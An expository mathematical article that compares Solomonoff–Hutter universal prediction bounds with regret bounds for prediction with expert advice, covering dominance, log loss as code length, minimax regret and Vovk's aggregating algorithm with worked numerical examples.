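# Solomonoff–Hutter prediction bounds compared with regret bounds in online learning

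## What do the two kinds of bound promise?

Sequential prediction means guessing each symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it, with the right answer revealed after each guess. In two mathematical theories, a predictor with no special knowledge of its data can provably do nearly as well as a well-informed one. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff founded in the 1960s and Marcus Hutter later extended, assumes that some computable probability distribution generates the sequence. Its theorems bound how far a universal predictor falls short of one that knows the distribution. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of online learning, assumes nothing about the source of the data. Its theorems bound how far the predictor falls behind the best of a given set of rivals. Both kinds of bound contain a term that grows with the complexity of whatever the predictor has to match.

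Both theories study the same task. Symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ come from a finite alphabet, here mostly $\{0,1\}$. At step $t$ the predictor sees the past $x_{<t} = x_1 \dots x_{t-1}$ and makes a prediction. Then $x_t$ appears, and a loss function assigns a number to the prediction and the symbol together. The prediction may be a symbol, with loss 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or a probability for each symbol, or an action such as taking an umbrella. The total loss over all steps means little on its own, since no predictor can expect to guess fair coin flips correctly more than half the time. Both theories therefore bound the difference between the predictor's total loss and that of a reference predictor, but they use different reference predictors.

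### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose a distribution $\mu$ over infinite sequences generates the data, and write $\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability it gives to the next symbol $x_t$ after the past $x_{<t}$. Someone who knew $\mu$ could choose the prediction with the smallest expected loss at every step, and no other predictor could achieve a smaller expected total loss. The *expected excess loss* of a predictor is its total loss minus that of this informed predictor, both averaged over sequences drawn from $\mu$.

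In practice nobody knows $\mu$. Solomonoff's proposal of 1964, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend as an answer to the old philosophical problem of induction, was to use all computable candidates at once and give the simple ones more weight. The measure of simplicity is the prefix Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$: the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes the distribution $\nu$. "Self-delimiting" means that no valid program is the beginning of another. It follows that the numbers $2^{-K(\nu)}$ add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior weights. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

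$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n}), \qquad w_\nu \approx 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ symbols. To predict, one uses $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ as if it were the true probability.

The mixture learns by updating its weights after each symbol. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\nu$ by $\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})/\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, so candidates that gave the symbol a higher probability than the mixture did gain weight. For example, if the only candidates are a fair coin and a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, and they start with equal weight, the mixture assigns probability 0.7 to a 1. If a 1 comes up, the weight of the biased coin rises from 0.5 to about 0.64, and the mixture assigns probability of about 0.76 to another 1.

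How fast does $\xi$ approach $\mu$? Solomonoff proved the central theorem in 1978 and restated it thirty years later in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. For binary data,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu),$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ averages over sequences drawn from $\mu$. The sum runs over all time, yet the right-hand side is a fixed number. The proof needs only one property of the mixture, *dominance*: $\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every sequence $x$ and every candidate $\nu$.

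$K$ depends on the programming language, and changing the language shifts it by a bounded amount, which is why Rathmanner and Hutter add an unspecified constant to their version of the bound. Some programs print part of a sequence, then run forever without printing more, so the raw mixture's probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to slightly less than 1 at each step. Solomonoff rescales them to sum to 1, and the bound above applies to the rescaled mixture.

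If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 100 bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most $100 \times 0.693 / 2 \approx 34.7$. Each step at which $\xi$ differs from the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470, however long the sequence is. By Markov's inequality, the chance of more than 34,700 such steps is below one in ten.

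The bound does not fix when those steps occur. Solomonoff concludes that the errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, but a finite sum only forces this on the squared errors at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, so a large error can still come late. In his own example, a predictor answers questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, and then the questions turn to linguistics and the errors jump. The theorem still holds because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description, and its larger $K$ allows for the new errors.

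Some sources state the same theorem with twice the constant. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, allows any finite alphabet and defines $S_n$ as the expected sum, over the first $n$ steps, of the squared differences for *all* symbols. His bound is $S_n \le \ln(1/w_\mu)$, which equals $K(\mu)\ln 2$ when $w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, or 69.3 in the example. With two symbols, the error on 0 is the error on 1 with its sign reversed, so $S_n$ counts each square twice and the two statements agree.

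If $\mu$ is deterministic, meaning it gives probability 1 to a single sequence, the bound involves no average over the data. Rathmanner and Hutter state that in this case the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong symbols sum to at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. If $K$ is 100 bits, the mixture gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less on at most 138 steps.

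The Solomonoff–Hutter bounds assume the realizable case, in which $\mu$ belongs to the class that the mixture covers. This is a weak assumption when the class contains all computable distributions. Hutter relaxes it to allow some $\mu$ outside the class. If the total relative entropy (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between $\mu$ and some member $\hat\mu$ is at most $c$, the bound becomes $\ln(1/w_{\hat\mu}) + c$.

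### Bounds for expert advice

The other school began in the 1950s, when James Hannan and David Blackwell studied players who repeat a game many times and want to do, on average, about as well as the best fixed move in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, trace the subject back to them. Computer scientists reached the same problem in the late 1980s. Alfredo De Santis, George Markowsky and Mark Wegman combined a pool of probability forecasters in 1988, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published their Weighted Majority algorithm in 1989, and Volodya Vovk followed with *Aggregating strategies* (1990). Vovk wanted a total loss not much above that of the strategies in a pool "whatever states of Nature", and he presented his method as a generalisation of both Weighted Majority and the Bayesian rule.

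An *expert*, in this literature, is any rule that makes a prediction at each step and whose loss one can record. It may be a simple formula, a large program or a black box with private information. The predictor hears the experts' predictions, makes its own, and then the symbol appears. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi allow the sequence to be random, deterministic, or the work of an adversary who adapts to the predictor. The *regret* against expert $i$ after $n$ steps is

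$$R_{i,n} = L_n - L_{i,n},$$

the predictor's total loss minus the expert's total loss on the same sequence.

Even under these rules, one can prove a bound without using probability. In the simplest case, $N$ experts each predict the next bit, and one of them, nobody knows which, never errs. The predictor follows the majority of the experts that have not yet been wrong. Each of its mistakes eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or ten if there are 1,024 experts.

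Weighted Majority extends the argument to pools in which every expert errs. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the revised report of their work, give each expert a weight and multiply it by a factor $\beta<1$ when the expert is wrong, where the simpler scheme would discard the expert. With $\beta = 1/2$, the predictor makes at most about $2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$ mistakes if the best expert makes $m$. With 1,024 experts and $m = 20$, that is 72. The factor 2.41 is a nuisance, since it also multiplies the expert's own mistakes. Later bounds bring it down to 1 and take the form

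$$L_n \;\le\; L_{i,n} + (\text{a term in } k_i) \qquad \text{for every expert } i \text{ and every sequence},$$

where $k_i = \ln(1/w_i)$ is the complexity of the expert, measured by its prior weight $w_i$. With $N$ equal weights, $k_i = \ln N$.

For a concrete instance, take losses between 0 and 1 that are convex in the prediction, and let the predictor average the experts' predictions with weights proportional to $w_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}$, where $\eta > 0$ is a learning rate. A result that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set as an exercise then gives, for prior weights that sum to 1,

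$$L_n \le L_{i,n} + \frac{k_i}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

An expert with weight $2^{-100}$ has $k_i \approx 69.3$. Over 10,000 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the predictor loses at most about 818 more than this expert, or 0.08 per step. The last term of this bound grows with $n$, while Solomonoff's bound of 34.7 does not. This difference alone shows little, because the 34.7 limits squared errors in probability and the 818 limits excess loss. Whether a regret bound needs a growing term depends on the loss function.

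### What each side gives up

| | Solomonoff–Hutter bound | Expert bound |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the data | They come from some distribution $\mu$ in the class | None |
| Rival | The predictor that knows $\mu$, and so any predictor at all | Only the experts in the pool |
| What the average runs over | The data | The predictor's own random choices, if it makes any |
| What the class contains | Probability distributions | Prediction rules |

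According to Hutter, expert methods perform well in any environment, but only relative to the given experts. He says the mixture competes with the best possible predictor, but "only in expectation" and only for the given class of environments.

A regret bound compares a predictor only with the experts in the pool, so low regret does not guarantee accurate prediction. Suppose the pool holds two experts, one that always says 0 and one that always says 1, and the sequence is 010101… Each expert is wrong half the time, so a predictor that is also wrong half the time has no regret, even though it has not learned the pattern. The universal mixture soon predicts this sequence almost perfectly, because its class includes the very short program for alternation.

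The opposite failure occurs when an adversary always chooses the next bit to be the symbol with lower probability under $\xi$. A predictor that always guesses the more probable symbol is then wrong at every step. Solomonoff's theorem does not apply because the sequence cannot be computable. If it were, the deterministic bound would allow only finitely many such errors. A regret bound still applies, but it may guarantee little if every expert in the pool also predicts badly.

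As the row on averages shows, "expected loss" refers to different averages in the two literatures. In Solomonoff's setting the average is over random data, and the predictor is deterministic. With expert advice, the average is over the predictor's own random choices. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues compare the predictor's expected number of mistakes with the number the best expert makes on the same bits, and they assume nothing about how those bits arise. As Hutter explains, if the predictor turns a forecast of 0.7 into a yes-or-no decision by saying 1 with probability 0.7, its chance of error is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The predictor needs this randomness because an adversary can make any deterministic yes-or-no predictor wrong at all $n$ steps. One of the two constant experts (always 0 or always 1) is wrong at no more than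 half of them, so the regret is at least $n/2$.

### Complexity in both theories

$K$ can also appear in expert bounds, because they hold for unequal prior weights. The pool may even be infinite, as long as the weights have a finite sum. Littlestone and Warmuth give expert $i$ in a countable pool the weight $1/(i(i+1))$ and show that their algorithm makes at most a constant times $(\log i + m_i)$ mistakes, where $m_i$ is the number that expert $i$ makes. The finite sum limits how many experts can have low complexity. If the weights sum to 1, at most $2^{100}$ experts can have a weight of $2^{-100}$ or more, however they are ordered.

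Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, consider a universal class of experts alongside the universal class of distributions. Every program on a fixed universal machine is an expert that reads the history and prints a decision, with a default used if it never prints one. A program of length $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. The largest weight of a given rule is therefore $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is now the complexity of the *rule*, and its term in the regret bound is $k = K \ln 2$, the same quantity as in Hutter's bound on $S_n$. For bounded losses, Hutter (2004), in *Online Prediction*, also obtains bounds of the form $\sqrt{\text{loss} \times \text{complexity}}$ in both settings, with arbitrary weights.

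The two classes still differ. Given a known loss function, each distribution $\nu$ yields an expert that makes the best prediction according to $\nu$, and a program for this expert need be only slightly longer than the program for $\nu$. Rathmanner and Hutter accordingly describe the computable environments as the "experts" of Solomonoff's mixture. An expert does not in general yield a distribution, because it may output only decisions and no probabilities. Poland and Zeugmann consider it a drawback that expert algorithms of this kind do not estimate probabilities, and they expect these algorithms to predict worse than a Bayesian method wherever accurate estimates are possible and useful.

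## Why do the two bounds coincide when loss is measured as code length?

Under log loss, experts are equivalent to probability distributions over sequences. Each expert must give a probability to every possible next symbol, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The product of these probabilities along a sequence is a probability for the whole sequence, so each expert defines a distribution over sequences. Conversely, any such distribution defines an expert through its conditional probabilities. The same mixture $\xi$ can therefore serve in both theories, and one short inequality gives both bounds.

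### Probability as code length

In data compression, log loss corresponds to codeword length. Suppose a sender assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to every possible message of $n$ symbols, and no codeword is the beginning of another, as with self-delimiting programs. By the Kraft inequality, such a code with lengths $\ell(x)$ exists exactly when $\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$. For any distribution $P$ over the messages, the lengths $-\log_2 P(x)$, rounded up to whole numbers, meet this condition. Conversely, any such code defines probabilities proportional to $2^{-\ell(x)}$. Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a distribution, up to rounding.

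With arithmetic coding, the rounding adds less than one bit to the whole message, whereas coding every symbol separately could add up to a bit per symbol. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. After $n$ symbols the interval has width $P(x_{1:n})$, and a binary fraction of about $-\log_2 P(x_{1:n})$ digits is enough to identify it. The coder uses only the probabilities of the next symbol, so any sequential predictor can be used to compress data.

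With base-2 logarithms, regret is therefore the number of extra bits that the predictor's code uses compared with an expert's code, which information theorists call redundancy. The earlier mixture, with equal weight on a fair coin and a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, gives the sequence 11 the probability $(0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53$, a code length of 0.92 bits. The biased coin alone needs 0.30 bits. The mixture uses 0.61 more bits because it splits its weight between the two coins, and this excess can never be more than one bit.

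The limit is one bit because naming one of two coins takes one bit. In the lecture notes *COS 511*, Schapire and Tai (2014) compare the mixture with a sender who has $N$ compression methods, tries them all on the finished message, and transmits the number of the best method followed by its output. The number takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or ten for 1,024 methods. The mixture achieves the same guarantee without waiting for the end of the message. With unequal weights, a program of $K(\nu)$ bits that describes $\nu$ replaces the method's number.

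Regret under this loss can also be interpreted through gambling. A bettor stakes all their capital in each round, divided in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Their capital is then multiplied by the winning symbol's predicted probability times its odds. As Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out, the odds cancel when two bettors are compared, and the logarithm of the ratio of their final capitals is the regret. Betting with the mixture is equivalent to giving each expert $i$ a share $w_i$ of the starting capital and never moving money between experts. The bettor therefore ends with at least $w_i$ times what expert $i$ would have ended with by betting all of the starting capital.

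### From dominance to Solomonoff's theorem

The derivation has four steps. The first adds up the losses. Because conditional probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and the total log loss of $\xi$ depends only on the probability of the whole sequence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\ln \xi(x_{1:n}).$$

The second step is dominance. The mixture $\xi(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms, with $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, gives

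$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(x_{1:n}) + K(\nu)\ln 2 \qquad \text{for every } \nu \text{ and every } x_{1:n}.$$

This is already an expert bound. It involves no expectation, requires no assumption about the data, and has no term that grows with $n$. Solomonoff's rescaling preserves the bound because it can only raise the probability of each symbol. The algorithm is also the one used in online learning, where an expert $\nu$ with past log loss $L_\nu$ gets weight $w_\nu e^{-\eta L_\nu}$. When the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, this weight equals $w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})$, which after normalisation is the Bayesian posterior weight.

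The assumption about $\mu$ enters at the third step. Suppose that the data come from some $\mu$ in the class. Put $\nu = \mu$ in the inequality and average over $\mu$:

$$D_n \;=\; \mathbf{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

$D_n$ is the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $\xi$ over the first $n$ symbols. It is also the expected excess loss, because no predictor has a smaller expected log loss than $\mu$ itself. One could average the expert bound over any other source and it would remain true, but it would then compare two imperfect predictors, $\xi$ and $\nu$. Only when $\nu$ is the source does the difference measure how far $\xi$ is from the truth. In that case $D_n$ splits into one expected term per step,

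$$d_t = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})},$$

and each $d_t$ is positive unless the two predictions agree.

The last step turns the bound on relative entropy into a bound on squared error. For two symbols, Pinsker's inequality gives $2\,(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t}))^2 \le d_t$. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.6, the left side is 0.0200 and the right side is 0.0204. Summing over $t$ and dividing by 2 gives Solomonoff's bound of $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$.

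The expert bound holds for every sequence, so averaging it gives Solomonoff's theorem. The reverse does not follow, because individual sequences can exceed a bound that holds only on average.

The theorem does not hold for a predictor that follows only the single best model, even though a two-part code satisfies the same length bound. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, studied prediction with the $\nu$ that minimises $K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x)$, the "minimum description length" rule. Its total squared error is finite if $\mu$ is in the class, but the bound is exponentially worse than the mixture's, and they show that this bound is sharp even for classes that contain only biased coins. In one version of the rule, the first step of the derivation fails because the numbers $\max_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ are not the probabilities of a distribution. The values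 for the possible continuations can add up to more than the value for the past, and rescaling them adds to the loss.

### When the truth is outside the class

An example with two experts shows how much the third step contributes. One expert always assigns probability 1/3 to the symbol 1, the other always assigns it 2/3, and each has prior weight 1/2. The data are flips of a fair coin. By dominance, the mixture's regret against the better expert is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for any number of flips.

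The mixture's predictions are nevertheless poor. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of the second expert, and each 0 halves them, so after $n$ flips the odds are $2^{S}$, where $S$ is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. $S$ is a random walk, typically about $\sqrt n$ from zero, and a lead of just five flips gives one expert 97% of the weight. At step 10,000 there is only about a 4% chance that the lead is smaller than five. The mixture therefore spends most of its time very close to 1/3 or 2/3 and occasionally moves from one to the other. Near either value, its squared error is close to $(1/6)^2 = 1/36$ per step.

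Over 10,000 flips, the expected sum of squared errors is about 265. If the fair coin had been one of two equally weighted candidates, Solomonoff's theorem would have limited this sum to 0.35, however many flips there were. The mixture's log loss is about 560 nats higher than that of a predictor that gives heads probability 1/2, but at most 0.69 nats higher than the better expert's.

The mixture $\xi$ fails here because it averages the probabilities the two experts assign to whole sequences. Averaging their predictions of 1/3 and 2/3 at each flip would give exactly the right probability. Hutter shows that his theorems still hold if $\mu$ is itself an average over whole sequences, which here means a source that picks one of the two experts at the start and follows it forever. A fair coin corresponds to a source that picks afresh at each flip. His allowance for a "nearby" distribution in the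 class does not cover this case either, because the relative entropy between the fair coin and each expert grows by 0.059 nats per flip without limit.

The universal mixture cannot fail in this way because the class of all computable distributions contains the fair coin, but any practical method with a smaller class can.

### Realizable and non-realizable prediction

Daniil Ryabko put the two settings in one framework by treating a class $\mathcal{C}$ of distributions both as possible sources and as possible predictors. His main criterion is the relative entropy per symbol, and a predictor does well if this tends to zero. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) distinguishes three demands on a single predictor. The realizable demand is to predict well whenever the source belongs to $\mathcal{C}$. A stronger demand is to predict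 well every source that some member of $\mathcal{C}$ predicts well. The "fully agnostic" demand is to do at least as well as every member of $\mathcal{C}$ on every source.

For a countable class such as Solomonoff's, the mixture meets all three demands, because dominance keeps its regret against each member below a constant. For uncountable classes, where no prior can give every member a positive weight, Ryabko proves that each demand is strictly harder than the one before.

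In his first example, $\mathcal{C}$ contains a source for every binary sequence $s$. The source follows $s$ with probability $1 - 1/(n+1)$ at step $n$, and after its first departure from $s$ it flips a fair coin at every step. The chance that it is still following $s$ after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, so its data soon look like coin flips, and a predictor that always answers 1/2 meets the requirement of the realizable case. On $s$ itself, the source built for $s$ has a total loss of only $\ln(n+1)$ after $n$ steps. No single predictor can do this well on every sequence, because an adversary that always picks the less probable symbol makes it lose at least one bit per step.

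The two demands can also differ for more natural classes. A known predictor meets the realizable demand for all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, but Ryabko shows that no predictor meets the agnostic demand for this class. For processes with finite memory, a mixture over rational parameter values does meet it. Under total variation, a much stricter criterion that compares the forecasts of all future events and not just the next symbol, a solution to any one of the three problems solves the other two. However, very few classes have a solution under this criterion, and even the set of all biased coins has none.

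For the two weaker demands, Ryabko showed that whenever some predictor succeeds, so does a Bayesian mixture over countably many members of the class. He conjectured that this fails for the agnostic demand, and proved it in *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016). In his example, the class contains one predictor for each sequence in which 1s have a long-run frequency of 1/3. The predictor behaves like a coin of bias 1/3 along its sequence and, after any departure from it, outputs a third symbol, 2, forever. Each predictor loses 0.92 bits per symbol on its own sequence, and a plain coin of bias 1/3 has the same loss on all of them. A mixture of the specialised predictors incurs this loss plus a further 0.92 bits per symbol for identifying the right predictor. Averaged over typical sequences, its loss is at least 1.84 bits per symbol, compared with 1.58 for guessing uniformly among the three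 symbols. The plain coin avoids the extra loss, but it is neither in the class nor a mixture of its members. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the members, including those used in expert advice, fail on the same example.

### The price of a continuous parameter

Some uncountable classes are easier to handle. The most common ones in statistics have a few continuous parameters, and the simplest example is a coin whose bias $\theta$ may be any number between 0 and 1. Each value of $\theta$ has prior weight zero, so $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and dominance in its original form is useless. But neighbouring values of $\theta$ give nearly the same probabilities, and we can replace the sum in $\xi$ with an integral over a prior density.

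With a uniform density this gives Laplace's rule, which predicts 1 with probability $(h+1)/(m+2)$ after $m$ flips with $h$ ones. Its largest regret over $n$ flips against the best bias in hindsight is exactly $\ln(n+1)$, reached when all flips come out the same. Krichevsky and Trofimov gave more weight to extreme biases by using the density $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$. Their rule predicts 1 with probability $(h+\tfrac12)/(m+1)$, and its regret is at most $\tfrac12\ln n + \ln 2$ on every sequence. For 10,000 flips the two bounds are 9.2 and 5.3 nats.

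Hutter explains the factor $\tfrac12$ by how precisely the data determine $\theta$. After $n$ flips, we can estimate $\theta$ only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so describing it more finely is no use. For 10,000 flips the precision is 0.01, and picking one of 100 values takes 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats, which is $\tfrac12 \ln 10{,}000$. With $d$ parameters, the description takes about $\tfrac d2 \ln n$ nats.

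Both schools arrive at this number. On the Bayesian side, Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, assumed that the data are independent draws from a member of the family and computed the relative entropy $D_n$. In the form that Hutter quotes,

$$D_n = \frac d2 \ln\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac12 \ln\det J(\theta) + \ln\frac{1}{w(\theta)} + o(1),$$

where $w(\theta)$ is the prior density at the true parameter, $J(\theta)$ is the Fisher information (a measure of how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameters), and $o(1)$ is a remainder that vanishes as $n$ grows. Hutter proved an upper bound of the same order for dependent data, and Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtained a comparable result for sources that are both dependent and non-stationary.

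The worst-case side starts from the minimax regret, the smallest value that any predictor can guarantee for its largest regret over all sequences of length $n$. Yuri Shtarkov found it exactly, for any class $\mathcal{F}$:

$$V_n(\mathcal{F}) = \ln \sum_{x_{1:n}} \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} f(x_{1:n}).$$

The optimal predictor gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any member of the class gives it. For two flips of a coin of unknown bias, the highest probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1. They add up to 2.5, so the predictor assigns 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and its regret is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ on all four sequences. Any other distribution must give a lower probability to at least one sequence, and its regret on that sequence is larger.

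This predictor requires knowing $n$ in advance. After a first 1, it assigns probability 0.8 to another 1 if the game lasts two flips, but 0.795 if it lasts three. In general, it also requires sums over exponentially many sequences. Mixtures avoid both problems with only slightly more regret. The minimax regret for the coin is $\tfrac12\ln n + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac\pi2$ plus a vanishing term, or 4.8 nats for 10,000 flips, about half a nat below the Krichevsky–Trofimov bound. Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, modified the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture so that it also reaches the optimal constant.

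With the Krichevsky–Trofimov density, $\theta$ cancels from Clarke and Barron's formula for the coin, which leaves $\tfrac12\ln n + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac\pi2 - \tfrac12$ for any bias strictly between 0 and 1. The minimax regret, which assumes nothing about the source, is half a nat larger, however long the sequence. This is because regret compares the predictor with the bias that fits the data best in hindsight, and on average that bias fits half a nat better than the true one.

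Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for any predictor, and for most values of the number of 1s between 0 and $n$, only a small fraction of the sequences with that many 1s have regret far below $\tfrac12\ln n$. The worst case therefore does not depend on a few unusual sequences. The result does not extend to most sequences overall, because the great majority have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and a predictor that always answers 1/2 has low regret on those.

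A coin of bias 1/3 belongs to the continuous family, where regret grows logarithmically, yet Solomonoff's constant bound holds for it because 1/3 is computable. The universal mixture $\xi$ gives positive weight to that exact value, so its excess code length is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for all time. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable and have no such weight. For biases with these values, the excess is still only about $\tfrac12\ln n$, because the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is itself a computable distribution and therefore a member of the class. The code length of $\xi$ exceeds that rule's by at most the constant $K\ln 2$, where $K$ is the length of the rule's shortest program.

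Both bounds hold, so we can use the smaller one. If the shortest program for the bias has 100 bits, the constant bound becomes smaller only when $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ exceeds about 100, which takes about $2^{200}$ flips. For a bias of 1/3, it becomes smaller early. Hutter considers the assumption that the parameter is computable mild in practice, but he notes that bounds that vary smoothly with $\theta$ are preferred in traditional analysis, and $K$ does not vary smoothly.

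Regret grows faster than logarithmically in $n$ for larger families, such as all experts whose probability for a 1 never falls over time. No finite number of parameters describes this family, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi obtain a regret bound of order $n^{3/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their method measures the distance between experts by differences of log probabilities, which can grow without bound as probabilities approach zero. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, compare square roots of probabilities instead. They count how many representative distributions are needed so that, on every sequence, each expert has a representative within $\alpha$ of it at every step. If the logarithm of this number grows like $\alpha^{-p}$ with $p \le 2$, the minimax regret is at most of order $n^{p/(p+2)}$, up to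 logarithmic factors. The monotone experts have $p = 1$, which improves the exponent from 3/5 to 1/3.

For binary prediction with side information before each step, Jia and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds when $p \le 2$. Without side information, their measure can still far exceed the minimax regret. For renewal processes, in which the gaps between successive 1s are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt n$, but the logarithm of the number of representatives is at least of order $n$. Shtarkov's formula is exact for this class too, but the standard tools can evaluate it only in special cases.

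## For which other losses does complexity alone bound the regret?

Under log loss, the mixture's regret against expert $i$ is at most $k_i$ on every sequence, however long. For some other losses, Vovk's aggregating algorithm of 1990 guarantees regret of at most $k_i/\eta$, where the constant $\eta$ depends only on the loss function. One of these is square loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the bit that occurs. No algorithm can guarantee a bound of this form for absolute loss, the absolute value of that difference.

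### The aggregating algorithm

Write $\ell(p,y)$ for the loss of prediction $p$ when the outcome is $y$, and let the prior weights $w_i$ sum to 1. At step $t$, expert $i$ predicts $p_{i,t}$ and has past loss $L_{i,t-1}$. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Give expert $i$ the weight $w_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}$, and divide all weights by their total. Call the results $v_{i,t}$.
2. For each possible outcome $y$, compute the pool's pseudo-loss
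$$g_t(y) = -\frac1\eta \ln \sum_i v_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(p_{i,t},\,y)}.$$
3. Choose one prediction $p_t$ with $\ell(p_t,y) \le g_t(y)$ for every $y$.
4. Observe $x_t$ and update the experts' losses.

The pseudo-loss is a kind of average of the experts' losses that favours the smaller ones, so it never exceeds their ordinary weighted average. In general, no single prediction has exactly these losses. *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) therefore calls the result of the second step a "pseudoprediction". The third step replaces it with an allowed prediction.

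To prove the bound, let $W_t = \sum_i w_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, so that $W_0 = 1$. The pseudo-loss on the actual outcome is $g_t(x_t) = -\frac1\eta \ln (W_t/W_{t-1})$. When we add these terms over all steps, every $W_t$ except the first and last cancels:

$$L_n \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^n g_t(x_t) \;=\; -\frac1\eta \ln W_n \;\le\; L_{i,n} + \frac{k_i}{\eta}.$$

The last inequality holds because $W_n$ is at least as large as expert $i$'s own term, $w_i e^{-\eta L_{i,n}}$. With log loss and $\eta = 1$, $W_n$ is the mixture probability $\xi(x_{1:n})$, and the inequality is the dominance property of $\xi$. The proof works for any data, even with an infinite pool of experts, but it requires that the third step always be possible.

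### Mixable losses

A loss is *$\eta$-mixable* if the third step succeeds for every pool and every set of weights, and *mixable* if this holds for some $\eta > 0$. With two outcomes, each prediction $p$ can be drawn as the point with coordinates $e^{-\eta\ell(p,0)}$ and $e^{-\eta\ell(p,1)}$, so smaller losses give larger coordinates. The pool's pseudo-losses correspond to the weighted average of the experts' points, and the third step needs a prediction whose point is at least as large in both coordinates. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that such a prediction exists for every pool and every set of weights exactly when the region below and to the left of the curve of predictions is convex.

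For log loss with $\eta = 1$, the points are $(1-p,\,p)$, which form a straight line. The average of the experts' points lies on this line, and the only prediction that satisfies the third step is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so the algorithm is Bayes' rule.

For square loss the curve bulges outward as long as $\eta \le 2$, and one valid choice is

$$p_t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(g_t(0) - g_t(1)\big),$$

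cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose that one expert predicts 0 with weight 0.9 and another predicts 1 with weight 0.1. With $\eta = 2$, the pseudo-losses are 0.045 for outcome 0 and 0.753 for outcome 1. Any prediction between 0.133 and 0.212 satisfies both limits, and the formula gives 0.146. The weighted average of the two predictions, 0.1, does not, because its loss is 0.81 if a 1 occurs.

Some losses satisfy a stronger condition, *exp-concavity*, which requires $e^{-\eta\ell(p,y)}$ to be a concave function of $p$ for each outcome $y$. For these losses the plain weighted average is good enough, because Jensen's inequality shows that it satisfies the third step. Log loss is exp-concave with the same constant, $\eta = 1$, but square loss is exp-concave only for $\eta \le 1/2$. Against an expert of 100 bits, the weighted average therefore has a regret bound of 138.6 under square loss, compared with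 34.7 for the aggregating algorithm.

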